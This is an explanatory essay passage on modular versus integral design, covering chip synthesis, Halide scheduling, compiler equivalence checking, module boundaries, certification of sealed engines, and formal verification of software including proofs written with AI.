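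Chip designers use a similar method. They describe a circuit as nested modules, and a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. If the tool keeps the modules separate, each one has to work for any input. If it flattens them into one network first, it can remove logic that this chip doesn't need.

Suppose one module multiplies two 16-bit numbers, but the module around it always supplies four as one of them. A general 16-bit multiplier takes hundreds of gates or more. After flattening, the tool can replace it with wires that shift the other number two places. This is an extreme case, since a careful designer wouldn't have used a multiplier, and the usual gain is much smaller. By default, AMD's Vivado software flattens the design, optimises it and then rebuilds modules that resemble the originals, so that engineers can navigate the result.

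In 2012, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and colleagues introduced Halide, a programming language for image processing in which programmers write the algorithm separately from the schedule. The algorithm defines the value of every pixel, and the schedule determines the order of the work and where to store intermediate results.

One of their examples blurs a photograph in two steps. The first step averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours, and the second averages each result with those above and below it. The obvious modular program finishes the first step for the whole image before it starts the second. A large intermediate image doesn't fit in the processor's cache, so the program has to write it to main memory and read it back, which is slow.

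A schedule can instead make Halide run both steps on one strip of the image at a time. A strip 32 rows high needs first-step results for 34 rows, because the second step also uses the row above and the row below. The program therefore repeats about 6% of the first step's work, but the intermediate results stay in the cache.

In one test, a plain C++ version took 9.94 milliseconds per megapixel, while an expert's hand-optimised version and the Halide version each took 0.90. Much of that elevenfold difference came from using several processor cores and handling several pixels at once, so it overstates the benefit of merging the steps.

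If Halide's compiler is correct, a schedule can't change the output image, so a reviewer can check the blur by reading its two-line algorithm and ignore the schedule. The method suits calculations on regular grids. Someone still has to find a good schedule, which can be harder than writing the algorithm.

### Checking the merged version against the source

A reviewer who reads only the source has to trust the tool that merges it. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong machine code for some program. One remedy is equivalence checking, which compares the merged result with the source after every merge.

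For a chip, the checker pairs up the registers (the small stores that hold values between steps) in the two versions, then compares the logic that feeds each pair. It looks for any input that makes the two versions' outputs differ. Suppose the source contains "(a and b) or (a and c)" and the synthesis tool has shortened this to "a and (b or c)". The two expressions give the same result for all eight combinations of a, b and c.

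Trying every combination is impossible for larger circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Checkers instead use logical reasoning to show that no input makes the two designs produce different outputs. This works well enough to be routine in chip design. Large multipliers are difficult to check, though, as are designs in which the synthesis tool has moved the registers. Checkers compare only the logic, so engineers need other tools to check timing and heat.

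Software is harder to check because loops can repeat any number of times. Alive2, a checker that Nuno Lopes and colleagues described in 2021, found 47 new bugs in the LLVM compiler. But it follows loops only up to a limit and checks one function at a time, so it doesn't cover merging across functions.

A programmer can instead use a compiler that someone has proved correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. CompCert also optimises less aggressively. According to its developers, programs it compiled ran at about 90% of the speed of those compiled by an older GCC at a low optimisation setting on one type of processor. Using a proved compiler could therefore lose some of the speed gained by merging.

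### Fewer boundaries, in quieter places

A designer without a merging tool can use larger modules and put the boundaries where little crosses them. Whitney expects designers of physical products to prefer this to dividing a system into the smallest possible units.

Suppose a product has four parts in a chain. A and B exchange 1,000 messages a second, B and C exchange ten, and C and D exchange 1,000. Each part has ten possible states, and a reviewer checks every combination of states within each module.

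| Modules | Messages crossing a boundary each second | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separately | 2,010 | 40 |
| AB and CD | 10 | 200 |
| A and BCD | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| ABCD as one module | 0 | 10,000 |

Dividing the product between B and C removes 99.5% of the crossings and still leaves the reviewer only 2% as many combinations to check as in the undivided product. Separating A from the rest also gives two modules but leaves more crossings and more combinations to check, so the position of a boundary matters as well as the number of modules.

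Glek and Hubička describe how GCC does something similar after analysing a merged program. It splits the program into pieces of about equal size, and tries to minimise the references between them, so that several processors can share the remaining work.

The best evidence that coarser modules help comes from HongMeng's merged services and from Toshiba's version of the Cell processing unit, although Toshiba changed more than block size.

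Larger modules are harder to review when their parts are coupled. Judging by Frey and Hirschi's slider experiment, a module with four coupled variables would take a person about 12 times as long to adjust as one with two. The boundary with the least exchange across it may also be in the wrong place for repairs. For example, battery cells exchange a lot of power with the rest of the pack, but an owner may need to replace a few of them.

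The traffic between modules can also change with how the product is used. HongMeng's fully separate services suited routers but were too slow for phones. A count of messages also leaves out heat and vibration, which can pass from one module to another.

### Sealing an integral block

Sometimes only one part of a product has to be integral. Designers can then give that part a fixed interface, test it as a whole, and keep the rest of the product modular. The Princeton group's pixel structures are parts of this kind.

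Airliner engines are the most thoroughly tested example. Engineers must design many of an engine's parts together, but an airline can replace a whole engine with another of the same model. Regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, after tests that include releasing a fan blade at full speed to see whether the casing contains it.

Tests of a sealed block can miss rare failures. If a block passes n independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident of this:

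Failure rate < 3 ÷ n

3,000 successful tests suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests. These estimates apply only if the tests resemble real use. A digital block with a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A block that fails on just one of them, because of a flaw in the generator or deliberate tampering, would almost certainly pass testing.

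Reviewers also learn little about how a block will age by testing it when it is new. In 2010 a Rolls-Royce Trent 900 engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board. Australian investigators found that the factory had made one oil pipe with a wall too thin on one side. The pipe eventually cracked, leaking oil caught fire, and a turbine disc burst. Fragments went through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems, but the crew landed safely.

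The engine model had passed its certification tests, but this engine had a defect that took time to cause a failure. The failure then spread into the aircraft, but not through the bolts, pipes and cables in the interface specification. Inspecting the defective pipe could have revealed the fault, but testing the whole engine's thrust could not.

Sealing also makes later changes more expensive. Whitney writes that engineers who replace one part of an integral system have to build and test another whole system to find any new interactions. Even modular products usually get a final test as a whole. In 2002 he noted that Dell tested every finished computer, mainly to find faulty modules.

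### Proving properties of an integral design

A proof about software can cover every input that the specification allows, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. To write a proof, people or AI systems first state a property precisely and build a mathematical model of the machine. They then write a proof that the program has the property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

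The classic example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A proof showed that its C code meets a formal specification, assuming among other things that the hardware works as modelled. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C.

AI has made such work much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs that its model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described Google DeepMind's proofs about the software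 behind the Signal messaging app.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The C code follows its specification | 239 test programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Key security properties, such as authentication and the secrecy of past messages |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About a billion | 6.5 million |
| Main limits | Assumes correct hardware | Inputs under 64 MB, one thread, fixed memory, a model of Linux and of one type of processor | A test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library |

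Even with a limit of 64 MB, the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits, so testing could not have given the same guarantee. But the property is so narrow that a library that decoded every picture upside down could satisfy it, provided no assertion in the test program checked which way up the picture was. Proving that a program never crashes is a weaker result than proving that it does its job, so the effort is not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years.

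The proofs for the libraries and Signal apply to machine code, after the compiler has removed boundaries between functions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and notes that the approach also covers hand-written optimised machine code. For the property such a proof covers, reviewers don't have to trust the compiler or check that its output is equivalent to the source.

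People still have to check the specification and the model of the machine. For Signal, these come to about 26,000 lines, which is only 0.4% of the length of the proof but still around 500 printed pages. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing good specifications becomes the bottleneck.

One way to check a specification is to apply it to a program with known faults. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that DeepMind's researchers tried their system on older versions of Signal, where it identified the known vulnerabilities and showed that those versions couldn't be proved secure. This makes it much less likely that the specification was too weak to be meaningful, though only for the kinds of fault they tried.

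Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He notes that CompCert and seL4 had bugs despite extensive peer review. The seL4 proofs, for example, don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns a secret by measuring how long another takes. AI has also made the number of proofs grow far faster than the number of people who can examine their specifications.

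A proof also doesn't explain how a design works. Zhu, Lu and Ding make this point in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) and suggest building a separate explanatory model alongside the working system. That model could give reviewers a modular account of an integral design. But a clear explanation can still be wrong, so someone would have to check it against the real design. The paper's two worked examples are hypothetical.

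A proof also doesn't make a design easier to change. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that one new feature in seL4 changed less than 5% of the code but required about 17% of the original proof effort, because the feature interacted with so much of the rest of the code. AI may make it possible to update proofs with little effort, but whoever wants the change still has to work out what it will affect, as in any coupled design.

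### Why machines have no compiler

Mechanical engineers would benefit greatly from a tool that turned a modular design into an equivalent, lighter one-piece version. Software already optimises shapes and merges parts for 3D printing, but engineers can't check the results as fully as chip designers can check theirs.

Whitney attributes the difference to what a description contains. A chip's description covers logic and connections, which stay the same at every step from the first diagram to the patterns the factory prints. A simple diagram of an automatic transmission shows how the gears connect and when they shift, but not torque, bending, heat, wear, noise or how smoothly the car changes gear, all of which matter to the driver.

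Suppose a tool merged the metal box's separate layers for strength, sealing and cooling into one aluminium wall, and confirmed that the wall was strong enough, watertight and good at conducting heat. It would have preserved everything in the modular description. But a crack in the wall can now both weaken the box and let in water. Heat from the electronics passes through the metal that carries the load, and vibration may reach the electronics more easily without the filler between the layers. These effects come from merging the layers, so comparing the wall with the modular description can't reveal them.

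Merged software can have unexpected physical effects too. Jambor and colleagues describe a benchmark that ran far more slowly after link-time optimisation because its busiest loop ended up at an unfortunate address in memory. Its answers were still correct and moving the function fixed the slowdown, whereas a side effect in a high-power machine can destroy the product.

Engineers can add some of the missing physics to the description by simulating stress, heat and vibration in the merged part and comparing each with a limit. This partly replaces an equivalence check, and it works best for effects they already expect and can model well. Whitney warned that cracks, fatigue and corrosion can depend on details of shape too small to model or even detect. Simulation has improved a great deal since 2002, but manufacturers still load, shake and heat real parts until they fail.
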